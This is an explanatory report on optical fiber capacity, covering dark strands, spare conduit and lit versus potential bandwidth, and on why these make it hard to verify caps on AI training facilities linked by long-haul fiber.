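# Unlit fiber, spare conduit and optical upgrades: why a visible cable does not reveal its capacity

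## The parts of a fiber link and the meanings of capacity

An optical fiber is a hair-thin thread of glass that carries data as light. Cables containing many fibers connect data centers, usually underground. How much data a cable carries depends on how many of its fibers have working equipment at the ends, how good that equipment is, and how much data users send. Almost none of this is visible from above ground. If two cables have the same thickness and run through the same kind of plastic pipe, one can still carry more than a thousand times as much data as the other.

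The difference matters to AI governance because one simple rule that governments or companies could agree on is a cap on the size of a single AI computing facility. Training a large model requires many thousands of chips to run at once and keep exchanging results. As long as that exchange has to stay on one campus, a cap on the campus also caps the training run. The cap limits training less once distant facilities can exchange results fast enough to train one model together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites near existing gas power plants, linked by a 4,800 km fiber network, and concludes that it is technically feasible. A verifier (whoever checks compliance with the cap) therefore has to ask about the bandwidth between facilities, which is the data rate a link can sustain, as well as the size of each one.

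Microsoft's two Fairwater data centers, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, are a real example. They are roughly 700 miles apart, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025), and are connected by a dedicated wide area network called the AI WAN. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first Wisconsin building was fully operational. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a feature on Microsoft's website, a manager explains that a network of sites supports a single training job. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, "You literally run a training job with all of them getting aggregated." Neither the feature nor Nadella's remark names a model that Microsoft or its customers trained across both states, so they are better evidence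 of the network's purpose than of how it has been used. Mauldin (2026) reports in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that OpenAI and Anthropic are also building private networks between their important data centers.

The sizes of the two sites show what a cap would miss. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts that site at 636 megawatts of computing power supply and the equivalent of 769,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) has 369 megawatts and 446,000 chips for its sister. Both would pass a cap of, say, 700 megawatts per facility. Together they draw about a gigawatt. (Wisconsin would break that cap later, since Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts there in 2028.)

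Microsoft built some of the network's cable new and repurposed the rest, which it had acquired years ago. This detail matters most for verification, because an observer who watched only for new trenches between Wisconsin and Georgia would have missed the repurposed cable, which was in place before anyone planned these data centers around it. An older Microsoft post on its global network mentions investment in "private fiber (sometimes called dark fiber)" for routes within cities, across land and under the sea. Dark fiber is fiber with no transmission equipment sending light through it.

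### Fiber miles and route miles

*Infinite scale*, Microsoft's technical post on the Atlanta site, gives the scale of the company's AI network as "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US", which readers can easily mistake for route miles. A fiber mile is one mile of a single glass fiber, or strand. A route mile is one mile of path along the ground, however many strands lie in it. One mile of trench holding one 864-strand cable adds one route mile and 864 fiber miles.

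SiliconANGLE mistook the figure for the length of the cables inside the Atlanta facility. Reading it as route miles would also be wrong. The Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) estimates that all long-haul routes in the United States total 95,000 route miles, and no single company laid more than that in a year. The same paper estimates that the country has 159 million long-haul fiber miles, so Microsoft's addition is less than a thousandth of the total. The association warns that exact data do not exist, and it calculated the fiber-mile figure by multiplying route miles by assumed averages for carriers per route, conduits per carrier and strands per conduit.

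The total of 120,000 fiber miles reveals very little about the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. That much fiber would cover 139 miles of route as 864-strand cable, or 10,000 miles as 12-strand cable. If all of it lay along a single 700-mile path, that path would hold about 170 strands. Microsoft did not say how many strands run between the two sites, or how the total divides between new and repurposed cable.

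The two measures can also grow at very different rates. Zayo, a company that leases fiber to others, has a network of 133,000 route miles (including city networks) and 15 million fiber miles, according to a grant report that Zayo (2026) filed with the US government. That averages about 113 strands per route mile. In its review of 2025, Zayo counted 899 new route miles and 1.15 million new fiber miles in North America. Its routes therefore grew by less than 1%, which would barely show on a map, while its fiber grew by roughly 8%. Denser cable on the new routes explains part of the gap, and new cable along old routes, which the trade calls overbuild, probably explains much of the rest.

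### From the trench to the light

A fiber link's route is the strip of ground it follows, often beside a road. Crews bury conduit (also called duct) along the route. Conduit is a plastic tube through which they can later pull or blow a cable. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Broadband Factors for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2021), an engineering report that the commission ordered for a planned state network, gives the usual depth as three to four feet. Technicians reach the cable through handholes, which are buried boxes placed at intervals with lids at the surface. Some cable hangs on utility poles instead, but a typical pole can support only two large cables, while even a modest bank of conduits holds dozens.

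The conduit holds the cable, a tough jacket around bundles or ribbons of strands. The cable's thickness is a poor guide to how many strands it holds. Manufacturers can fit more than 3,456 strands into a cable less than 1.3 inches across, and according to the California report, even the largest cables fit in a two-inch conduit. That report recommends at least 288 strands for the main cables of a statewide network, and 432 or 864 where routes converge near big cities. According to the Fiber Broadband Association, builders often lay several cables of 864 or 1,728 strands each on new long-haul routes.

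Operators normally use two strands together, one for each direction, as a fiber pair. Companies that sell amplifiers also call a fiber pair a "rail". Cisco writes of "fiber rails". Ciena advertises amplifiers for 128 fiber pairs in a single rack, and a slide that Xenos (2026) presented for Ciena at an International Telecommunication Union workshop lists the same product as "128 rails / rack".

One strand carries many data streams, or channels, at once because each travels on its own wavelength, a slightly different color of infrared light. The number of channels depends on how much of the spectrum the equipment can use and how closely it packs them. Nokia's *ICE7 1.2Tb/s high-performance coherent optics*, a product page, gives a spacing of 150 gigahertz and a usual usable range of 9.6 terahertz, so 64 channels fit. To use that range, an operator needs amplifiers for two neighboring parts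 of the spectrum, the conventional C band and the L band. Cisco says that adding the L band effectively doubles the capacity of a fiber pair. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, reports that the L band is becoming standard in nearly any long-haul network. An older link may well have only the C band, which has room for about half as many channels.

Each channel needs a transponder at both ends to turn data into light and back again, so 64 channels need 128 transponders. Xenos counts them the same way. A transponder used to fill a slot in a shelf of equipment, but it is now often a module small enough to plug into a switch.

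The line system runs between the transponders and consists of the amplifiers and filters that carry many channels together along a fiber pair. Light fades in glass, so a long route needs amplification about every 50 miles, in a small building usually called an amplifier hut. The Fiber Broadband Association notes that such a site needs power, road access and often more than an acre of land. A 700-mile link would need at least 13 of them. An amplifier boosts all the channels in its band at once without decoding them, so an operator can add a channel within that band to a working pair without building anything along the route. Each added pair, however, needs its own amplification in every hut. Xenos puts the load of a present-day hut at 16 pairs. Older huts can hold fewer. At an event that Cignal AI summarized, Cisco said a hut with a 3-kilowatt power budget could support four or five sets of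 C- and L-band amplifiers.

### Four meanings of capacity

Each layer of this equipment sets its own limit on the data rate. People call all of these limits "capacity", so four quantities need separate names.

Potential capacity is what a cable could carry if its owner lit every strand with the best optics on the market. Burdette (2025), in *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?*, defines it for submarine cables as the capacity when every fiber pair carries the maximum number of wavelengths at the highest possible bit rate. Burdette adds that it can rise without any change to the cable itself. Cables from the early 2000s gained potential capacity because their owners could buy better equipment for each end. A figure for potential capacity therefore means little without its date and the optics it is based on.

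Equipped capacity is what the installed line systems could carry if every channel had a transponder. Lit capacity is the sum of the data rates of the channels now switched on. SubTel Forum's *Submarine Cable Capacity, Ownership and Economics*, an industry guide, groups the two as "equipped or lit". This does little harm when the question is what a customer can buy, but it hides a difference that matters for verification. An operator can install amplifiers for 64 channels along the whole route, buy transponders for 20, and later add the other 44 by plugging in modules at the two ends.

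Traffic is the data that crosses the link. It cannot exceed the lit capacity, and SubTel Forum points out that it varies with demand, outages and the time of day.

Published capacity figures are seldom labeled with the kind of capacity they measure. One Microsoft post credits its cloud network with "more than 4 petabits per second (Pbps) of WAN capacity", then in the next sentence puts overall capacity at 18 Pbps. The larger number may include links within regions, or it may count something else. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told Patel of a "one petabit network" between neighboring Atlanta sites, also without saying which layer he meant. The US Federal Communications Commission is more careful. Its *Circuit Capacity Report*, a form for holders of capacity on international submarine cables, has separate columns for activated capacity ("i.e., lit") and non-activated capacity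 ("i.e., unlit"). It also separates capacity that the filer owns from capacity that it leases or holds under a long-term right of use. The figures are as of December 31.

### The arithmetic

The first three quantities come from one formula:

**capacity = fiber pairs × channels per pair × data rate per channel**

Potential, equipped and lit capacity differ only in which fiber pairs and channels they count. Potential capacity counts every pair in the cable, each carrying as many channels as it can. Equipped capacity counts only the pairs that have a line system, also filled with channels. Lit capacity counts only the channels that are on. Each figure is the rate in one direction, and the other strand of each pair can carry as much the other way.

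Suppose a cable has 864 strands, which make 432 pairs. Xenos gives 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) as a way to fill a pair today, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) per pair. In this example, the owner has put line systems on 8 pairs and switched on 20 channels on each, and the data sent fill 40% of what those channels can carry. A petabit (Pb) is 1,000 terabits.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Share of potential |
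|---|---|---|---|
| Potential capacity | 432 pairs × 64 channels × 800 Gb/s | 22.1 Pb/s | 100% |
| Equipped capacity | 8 pairs × 64 channels × 800 Gb/s | 410 Tb/s | 1.9% |
| Lit capacity | 8 pairs × 20 channels × 800 Gb/s | 128 Tb/s | 0.58% |
| Traffic | 40% of 128 Tb/s | 51 Tb/s | 0.23% |

The traffic would fit on a single full pair. All four numbers correctly describe the same cable on the same day, and the largest is 432 times the smallest.

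The steps from traffic to potential capacity differ greatly in the work they require. Going from traffic to lit capacity is a factor of 2.5, and the operator only has to send more data. Going from lit to equipped capacity is a factor of 3.2 and means adding 44 channels on each of 8 pairs. Each channel needs a transponder at both ends, for a total of 704. The last step, to potential capacity, is a factor of 54. It needs amplifiers for 424 more pairs in every hut along the route and about 54,000 more transponders, which is a large construction program even though it requires no new cable. But an operator doesn't have to equip every pair. Guthrie's one petabit per second would take 20 full pairs, less than 5% of the strands in this cable.

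The figure of 22.1 Pb/s depends on the choice of optics. Nokia advertises close to 100 Tb/s on a single pair, using a wider range of spectrum and faster channels, and at that rate the same cable could carry about 43 Pb/s. But the fastest channels do not reach as far. The Fiber Broadband Association describes 1,200 Gb/s per channel as a plan for shorter runs, while Nokia offers 800 Gb/s over 3,000 km and more. For sites as far apart as Wisconsin and Atlanta, 51.2 Tb/s per pair is therefore the safer assumption. An old line system with only the C band would cut the equipped figure by about half.

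It is normal for a cable to be almost entirely dark, so the small percentages in the table are not evidence of wrongdoing. Most of the cost of burying a cable is labor. The California report says materials are often only 10 to 25 percent of the cost, so it makes sense for a builder to bury far more fiber than it needs at first. Burdette makes a similar point about submarine cables, whose designers leave room for years of growth, and adds that a new cable with 5% of its potential lit can supply ten times the lit bandwidth of an old one that is full. This is a problem for a verifier, because an operator preparing to link two AI sites in secret would own much the same fiber as one planning for growth.

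### What a photograph, a map, a lease and a port counter reveal

A satellite photograph is good evidence about the buildings at the ends of a link. Epoch AI worked out its figures for Atlanta partly from satellite and drone images, using a model that infers power from the cooling equipment on the site. This works because more chips give off more heat, and the equipment that removes it is outdoors. Adding channels to a strand requires no comparable outdoor equipment. Photographs taken from the ground can show more. A picture of an open trench shows how many conduits went in, and a close picture of the cable may show the strand count if the maker printed it on the jacket. In the worked example, that count is 864, which gives 22.1 Pb/s under an assumption about the optics. A picture taken inside a hut could show amplifiers for eight pairs, which leads to the 410 Tb/s figure. No photograph of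 the cable or the huts gives the 128 or the 51.

A route map shows a verifier that a link exists, where it runs and about how long it is. The verifier can estimate the signal delay and the number of huts from the length. The map gives none of the four quantities, because the line looks the same for 12 strands as for 1,728.

A lease can be more exact. In October 2026 the company WhiteFibre began selling access to a cluster of AI chips spread over two data centers 83 km apart, which customers see as one machine. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cluster runs over 12 strands of dark fiber from Zayo. Those strands make six pairs, which at 51.2 Tb/s each could carry about 307 Tb/s. That is the maximum with those optics, though faster channels could raise it over so short a distance. The number of strands does not show how many channels WhiteFibre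 has switched on. A lease of finished bandwidth, where the carrier lights the fiber and sells a data rate, would show the rate the customer bought but nothing about the neighboring strands.

Leases are limited evidence in other ways. A company that owns its cable has no lease for it, and the Fiber Broadband Association reports that the largest data center operators prefer to install their own fiber in their own conduit. Those operators also want three or four separate routes out of each site, often from two different providers, so a single contract may cover only a fraction of the link. SubTel Forum cautions that the label on a contract, whether "lease" or "indefeasible right of use", does not by itself prove who controls the cable or the equipment on it. The date of a contract can also mislead, as with the fiber that Microsoft bought years before Fairwater.

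Only a port counter gives direct evidence of the two smallest numbers, lit capacity and traffic. A port is the socket on a switch or router that a transponder plugs into or connects to, and its counter is the machine's running total of the data that have passed through it. Two readings and the time between them give the average traffic, and the port's rated speed gives the lit capacity behind it. In the example, a verifier who could read all 160 ports at one end would find 128 Tb/s lit and 51 Tb/s in use. If the operator showed only 100 of them, the verifier would find 80 Tb/s lit and could not tell from the counters that any ports were missing. The other 848 strands in the cable are dark and have no port to read.

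## Dark strands and how they are lit

The 848 dark strands in the worked example are the same kind of glass as the 16 lit ones. Lumen, which owns and leases fiber across the United States, says in *What is dark fiber?* that dark and lit fiber are physically identical. How fast a link could grow therefore depends on how many dark strands its operator can obtain and how much work it takes to equip them.

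### Why owners bury more glass than they use

Burying fiber costs far more than the fiber itself. In a survey of companies that build broadband networks, published in January 2026, the Fiber Broadband Association found a median cost of $18 per foot for underground fiber, or about $95,000 per mile. Public prices for the cable alone are older. *Cost of Optical Fiber Versus Kite String*, a 2014 blog post, quotes $2,000 per mile for a 6-strand cable and $50,000 for an 864-strand one, or about $56 per mile for each extra strand. Digging again later to add one strand would cost about 1,700 times as much as including it in the original cable.

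A whole cable of extra strands is still a real expense. Suppose a builder needs 24 strands now. At the 2014 prices, a cable of that size would cost about $3,000 per mile, and the 864-strand cable would cost $47,000 more. If a second trench costs $95,000, the big cable pays for itself only if the builder sees about an even chance of having to dig again without it. A 288-strand cable adds about $15,000, so one chance in six is enough. (Burying spare conduit is another way to avoid the second trench.)

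Owners have other reasons for keeping strands dark. In *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002), Richard Mack of the research firm KMI says that engineers may design a cable for 25 or 30 years and that an owner may want to use it for 10 or 15 years before laying another. Some strands are backups in case the working ones fail, and others are reserved for new equipment. Ed DeLong of the carrier Broadwing, whose system could carry 80 channels on a fiber, expected to switch to unused pairs for a new technology long before he had filled the old ones.

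Fiber may cost more than it used to. Blackman (2026), in *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*, reports that AI data center construction is tightening the supply and that carriers are making large commitments to secure it. Even so, they are not laying cables with fewer strands. In April 2026 Zayo announced 8,000 route miles of construction containing more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of about 1,900 strands per route mile. That is 14 times the average of its network at the time.

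The Fiber Broadband Association assumes an average of 400 strands in each occupied long-haul conduit today, compared with 864 or 1,728 in new cables. Manufacturers have announced cables with as many as 16,000. Counts vary more in cities, where the 2014 post gives 6 to 24 strands near homes and businesses and more than 1,000 on backbone routes. Zayo bought a large metropolitan network in 2026, and its total grew by 76,000 route miles and 12 million fiber miles between April and August, according to its August announcement. The added network therefore probably averages around 160 strands per route mile.

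### Lighting a pair

Consider a company with AI sites 700 miles apart and a cable between the two regions in which some pairs are dark.

An organization that wants to light a dark pair first needs the right to use it. Unless it owns the cable, it has to lease the pair from a carrier, which may not want to lease it out. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, by Logan Kugler in Communications of the ACM, reports that a manager at the carrier Level 3 said his company decided case by case whether to sell fiber to competitors. A carrier that leases out a dark strand also gives up the chance to sell bandwidth over it later.

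Next, crews have to make the pair continuous, because a strand seldom runs unbroken from one data center to another. Cable comes on reels, and crews splice the lengths together by melting the strands end to end. Where routes meet, technicians splice the chosen strand to one in the next cable or connect the two with a short patch cord in a cabinet. Connecting the data centers at the ends of the route can be the hard part. The Fiber Broadband Association estimates that a randomly placed US data center would be 19.8 miles in a straight line from the nearest access point to the backbone, and 37.2 miles from the third nearest. If no cable covers that distance, crews have to dig to install one.

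Technicians then test the pair from end to end. An optical time-domain reflectometer sends pulses into a strand and times the faint reflections, which shows how long the strand is, how much light it loses and where a splice is bad or the glass is broken. Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Standard fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer at the wavelengths that long links use. Over 50 miles that comes to about 16 dB, which leaves about a fortieth of the light before any loss at splices. The technicians also measure dispersion, which makes pulses spread and blur into each other because different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds. Modern transponders correct most of the dispersion by computation, but engineers still need to know its size.

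On a route this long, the company must also add amplifiers for the pair in every hut, so crews have to visit a dozen or more places. A 622-mile route that Zayo recently finished between Oregon and Nevada has 13 amplifier sites, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. If the existing huts lack space or power, the company has to enlarge them or build new ones. Without amplifiers, the loss over 700 miles would be about 225 dB, and if a transmitter put one milliwatt into the strand, about one photon would reach the far end every seven weeks. Between two sites in the same city, the company can often skip amplifiers along the way.

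Engineers install the transponders only after that. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) describes the same order for the equipment of its time. A carrier bought amplifiers and filters with room for 8 to 40 channels, then added transmitter cards as needed, even one at a time. The pair counts as lit from the first channel, although a modern line system may have room for 63 more. To turn a channel on, engineers connect it to a router or switch, adjust its power so that it does not disturb neighboring channels, and check the error rate before sending real data.

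The time it takes to bring dark strands into service matters a great deal for an agreement because it sets the breakout time, which is how long an operator needs to go from permitted to prohibited capacity. Carriers announce when they finish a route, but they hardly ever publish how long it took to splice, test or light a pair on it. The published times are mostly for construction. Zayo's chief networks officer, Troy Lupe, said that a new long-haul network takes "years of planning, permitting and materials", as Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning* reports. A company that already holds a continuous pair, with room in the huts and transponders in stock, can skip those steps. It seems more likely to need weeks or a few months than years, but this is an inference from the work involved and should not go into a treaty as a measured number. New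 cable to the sites, or new huts, could push the time back toward years.

### The fiber glut dispute

People have argued before about how much fiber is dark. In the late 1990s, US carriers built long-haul networks very quickly, encouraged by a claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. Laser Focus World cites an industry report that traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom. The real rate was closer to doubling every year. After the crash, investors saw an enormous glut while fiber makers warned of a shortage, and both cited percentages to support their view.

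Hardy, writing in a trade magazine during the quarrel, noticed that people were comparing different quantities. Some had studied traffic, some had counted dark strands and others had counted empty slots in the equipment. The table sorts the main estimates by the quantity measured.

| Estimate | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, March 2001 | 3% | Average US traffic with active capacity |
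| Merrill Lynch, same study | 35% | Lit strands with all strands of US carriers |
| Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Under 9% | "Fiber" in use worldwide; probably traffic with capacity |
| TeleChoice, 2001 | About 20% | Lit strands with all strands on major US routes |
| TeleChoice, 2001 | 63% | Routes "at or near capacity" with all routes studied |
| TeleGeography, 2003 | 10% | Strands carrying traffic with all strands |
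| TeleGeography, 2003 | 10% | Lit channels with available channels on those strands |
| TeleGeography, 2003 | 1.3% | Lit capacity with potential capacity into Chicago |

TeleChoice, a consulting firm, studied 22 routes between the 12 largest US cities. The average route had 690 strands, of which about 150 were lit, according to Channel Futures' *Yes, Virginia, There is a Glut* (2001). eWeek reported that the networks on 14 of the routes were running at 70% of their capacity, and that only four routes showed a glut. With most strands dark, the 70% must refer to the capacity of the equipment already working. A route could therefore have four dark strands for every lit one and still be short of bandwidth to sell the next month.

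TeleGeography, a research firm, measured lit capacity as a share of potential capacity and got much smaller numbers, 1.3% for Chicago and 1.8% for Europe. If a tenth of the strands are in use and a tenth of the channels on them are lit, then 1% of all possible channels are lit, which is close to both figures. Chicago's potential capacity was 1,800 Tb/s, so about 23 Tb/s was lit. One fiber pair with today's optics could carry twice that.

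Merrill Lynch's worldwide figure is harder to interpret. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, gives it as the share of fiber "being utilized", and critics told him that such figures unfairly counted strands laid for future use. But Merrill Lynch thought 35% of US carriers' fiber was lit, so a worldwide lit share below 9% would require the rest of the world to have a much smaller share of its fiber lit. More likely, the bank compared traffic with capacity, as it did for the United States, and the word "fiber" was introduced later. The bank also changed its definition. Its 3% figure for the United States excluded bandwidth reserved for backup, but a year later it included that bandwidth and gave 6.6% for 2000 and 10.7% for 2002.

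The shortage forecast used the same 10.7% average utilization. OFS Fitel, which made fiber and had an obvious interest in selling more, assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average and concluded that peaks would need 107% of existing capacity. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was closer to five or six, which gives a peak of 54% to 64%, below the 70% at which planners usually add capacity. Laser Focus World puts Internet peaks at three or four times the norm, which would lower the figure to 32% to 43%. Average use alone cannot show whether there is a glut or a shortage; someone has to measure the peaks. All of these calculations cover only equipment already in service and exclude the dark strands.

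Estimates disagreed even when they measured the same quantity, putting the share of strands lit at 10%, 22% and 35%. The samples differed, and carriers treated the data as secret. TeleChoice's strand counts are perhaps the most useful of the three because they are route-specific, though the firm worked with carriers and sold the study for $2,500. Its forecast was poor, with the dark fiber running out within three years in two of three scenarios. A decade later, much of the capacity from the boom was still unlit, and according to Communications of the ACM nobody had a clear idea how much.

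In December 2002 slides titled *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who had studied Internet traffic at AT&T, broke down the sources of excess capacity in US long-distance networks. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, fiber miles grew about fivefold, and advances in optics multiplied what a strand could carry by about 100. Together they raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

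The demand figure follows from the growth rates Odlyzko gives. At the end of 1997, the Internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private lines and similar business services used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Over four years at those rates, the three parts grow by factors of 16, 3.8 and 1.5, and the total grows by a factor of 4.0. Odlyzko blamed forecasters for assuming an absurd growth rate for the Internet and then applying it to the whole network.

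If the optics had not improved, five times the fiber for four times the demand would have been a modest surplus, but the 100-fold improvement turned it into a glut. So a verifier who counts strands correctly can still misjudge potential capacity by a large factor if the count is a few years old. Odlyzko's factor of 500 refers to capacity that carriers could have installed, since most of them never bought the equipment.

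A national lit share is not much use for judging a particular link. Denver to San Francisco had the highest lit share that Channel Futures mentions, with 108 of its 212 strands in use. At the 51.2 Tb/s per pair used in the worked example, the remaining 52 pairs could carry 2.7 Pb/s, more than twice the capacity of the one-petabit network that Microsoft described in Atlanta. Several companies probably owned those strands, and the glass is now at least 25 years old.

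### Whether old strands still work

The age of the fiber is a serious objection. Network engineers discussed this in November 2023 on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), in a thread called *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. Odlyzko (2023) gave his impression that much of the fiber from around 2000 was never lit because better fiber came on the market, and he asked for solid data from even one large carrier. The replies contained anecdotes but no such data.

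The engineer Tim Požar described a large city-owned network that was abandoning its older fiber to pull in better cable with more strands. He said the old cable was worthless because nobody would maintain it and construction crews would eventually cut it. Dave Taht, who started the thread, had heard that some owners had lost the records of where their fiber was. Estimates of potential capacity should exclude dark strands like these, since a broken strand carries nothing and an operator can't splice a cable without knowing where it is.

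Other replies were more hopeful about the fiber itself. One participant, signing as Dan, wrote that the vast majority of long-distance fiber was G.652, the standard type, and should still work with many channels at once. Another pointed out that fiber unfit for 25 terabits over a long distance may work well within a city.

Much of the disagreement is about money. Hardy's article described old fiber as "stranded", meaning that a carrier could use it but would find it cheaper to install new fiber. Matthew Flanigan, who headed the Telecommunications Industry Association, said the same of much of the fiber then in the ground. A commercial carrier is right to write off such strands, but a company that wanted to link AI sites without attracting attention might accept extra amplifiers, or half the data rate, to avoid digging a new trench. A verifier should therefore count an old strand as usable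 until a reflectometer test shows a break or too much loss. The test is not difficult, but it requires access to the end of the strand.

Old fiber also still seems to have market value. Microsoft's AI network uses repurposed cable that the company had acquired years earlier. In July 2026 Verizon disclosed an agreement "well in excess of a billion dollars" for Google to connect data centers over Verizon's dark fiber. Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026) quotes Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, as saying the company had built the infrastructure "for a different era". According to Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google*, the network covers more than 500,000 route miles and includes the former MCI network. MCI was the name WorldCom took after its bankruptcy, so Google may be leasing some strands that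 date from the boom, but Verizon has not said which routes the deal covers. An analyst at New Street Research could not tell whether Verizon was reselling existing capacity or building new routes.

### Whether AI has used up the spare strands

A newer objection is that AI companies have taken what was left of the glut, and there is evidence of strong demand. Zayo's customers bought twice as much long-haul dark fiber in 2025 as in 2024, Data Center Frontier reports, and demand in some cities grew as much as 20 times. Other carriers and companies running very large data centers accounted for 95% of the long-haul purchases. Two months after the Google deal, Verizon signed an agreement with Corning for high-density fiber, according to KSL's *Verizon signs optical fiber deal with Corning to expand broadband*.

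Zayo's work with the chip maker Nvidia supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 they announced more than 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber, which appears to be the program Zayo had described in April without naming its main customer. About 3,000 route miles are on new routes, including Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. The other 5,000 or so follow routes where Zayo already has a network, including Dallas to Atlanta. A company would be unlikely to pay for new cable beside its old cable if it had plenty of good strands free there. On those routes the objection is probably right, or the spare strands are too few or too old for what the customers want.

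But a customer that leases a strand may install the equipment to light it at once, over several years or never. Google's billion dollars does not indicate how many strands there are or how many have a channel on them. Zayo told Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, that Nvidia is a customer of the new network and not a part owner. Zayo will offer the remaining capacity to others, and in April it had promised to keep "significant available capacity" beyond its commitments.

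When a carrier runs out of strands to lease, a newcomer has trouble building a link, but a company that leased early still holds its dark pairs and has already completed the first step toward lighting them. This kind of scarcity is therefore not reassuring for a verifier. Such holdings could be large. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Acquires Large US Dark Fiber Network* describes purchases of up to 100 pairs on a route with a potential capacity of 7.6 Pb/s, a figure that assumes 76 Tb/s on every pair. Nvidia has not confirmed the purchases.

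No carrier or agency appears to publish current data on the share of strands that are lit in US land cables. The closest statistics count buildings or fiber miles instead. Vertical Systems Group's *U.S. Fiber Lit Buildings to Exceed 2 Million in 2026* (2026) counts commercial buildings with working fiber service, but a building can have service even when nearly all the strands that reach it are dark. Lumen (2025) plans to add 34 million intercity fiber miles by the end of 2028, for a total of 47 million, but that total includes all fiber, lit or dark.

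Zayo reports bandwidth as well as strands. It added 393.6 Tb/s of optical capacity in the second quarter of 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo Adds Long Haul Fiber Routes and Full 400G Enablement*. Eight full pairs with present-day optics could carry that much, while the 1.15 million fiber miles Zayo added that year would make more than 800 pairs over a distance of 700 miles. This comparison gives only a rough sense of proportion, because the capacity was spread over a continental network. It does not give the share of strands that are lit, since Zayo's customers light their leased strands themselves and Zayo would not normally count what they install.

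## Spare conduit and new cable without digging

A company that runs out of dark strands may still be able to add fiber without digging. If the route's builders left an empty conduit beside the occupied one, crews can install a new cable in it from handholes along the road. An empty conduit contains no strands, so an inventory of dark fiber would miss this capacity.

### Conduits within conduits

Conduit on long routes is often one to two inches wide, though manufacturers make it as wide as six. The owner of a wide conduit can divide it with innerducts, narrower tubes of the same plastic that hold one cable each. A newer method uses fabric sleeves, which lie folded until a cable fills them. The California Public Utilities Commission's engineering report says crews can add sleeves even to a conduit that already holds a cable, where a second cable without a sleeve might tangle with the first.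 A microduct is a thinner tube for an especially thin cable. ITU's *L.156* (2018), the international recommendation on installing cable with compressed air, covers both microducts and ordinary conduit.

A photograph of an open trench can lead someone to underestimate how many cables it can hold, because the photograph shows the outer tubes but not how many cables fit in each.

Builders bury several conduits at once mainly for the same reason they install extra strands, which is to avoid paying for a second trench. They also want a spare in case one gets damaged, and other companies may want to lease their own conduit. Some freeway land is closed to later construction, so the first trench may be the only one. For its planned state network, the California report suggests two 2-inch conduits for immediate and near-term use, plus two to six more for later growth. Extra conduits add some cost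 because they need wider bores and larger handholes and are harder to steer around rock and other utilities.

Builders still install spare conduit. In May 2026 the fiber company Lightpath announced 327 miles of new route with multiple conduits, part of a link between Columbus and Chicago, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lightpath Takes On Some Midwest Longhaul* (2026). The new route will start with 864-strand cable.

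### Level 3's empty conduits

The largest known stock of spare conduit in the United States dates from the boom of the late 1990s, when the carrier Level 3 was building a 16,000-mile network between cities. Level 3 had planned six to eight conduits along the network. Fiber Optics Online's *Level 3 Ups Conduit Installation through Inter-city Network* (1999) reports that the company raised the number to ten, and to as many as twelve on busy stretches such as San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each conduit was 1.25 inches in diameter, and Level 3 planned to put fiber in only one at first. That would give it nine to eleven times as many spare conduits as most traditional telephone companies, which implies that those companies usually had about one spare.

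Lumen now owns this network. It bought the carrier Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen to acquire Alkira to accelerate its push into multi-cloud*. Qwest and another carrier, WilTel, also laid extra conduit, and most of it ended up with Lumen, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025).

A quarter century later, Lumen is filling these conduits for AI customers. Crews pull new cable through conduit already in the ground, which the trade calls an overpull. In 2025, Lumen had added more than 2.2 million fiber miles on just over 2,500 route miles by September 1 (Lumen, 2025). That averages about 880 strands per route mile, so nearly all of the new cable probably had 864 strands.

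The work went quickly. Lumen's *LUMN Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported 1,200 miles of new fiber on 16 routes. By the end of September, Lumen (2025) had completed more than 3,200 miles of overpulls on 27 routes, about 130% of its target for the whole year. That is about 2,000 more miles in three months at most, or at least 650 miles a month, which is close to the distance between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. But Lumen had crews on many routes at once, and they may have started some of those miles earlier, so this is not the speed at which one company could fill one route.

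At its 2026 investor day, Lumen said it had 17 million intercity fiber miles at the end of 2025. Lumen's *Declares completion of turnaround and outlines multi-year growth plan* (2026) keeps the target of 47 million by the end of 2028 and adds a plan for about 58 million by 2031. Adding 30 million fiber miles in three years would take about 950 route miles a month at the 2025 average of 880 strands, but only about 480 if every new cable had 1,728 strands. The 2028 target looks achievable if Lumen moves to denser cable.

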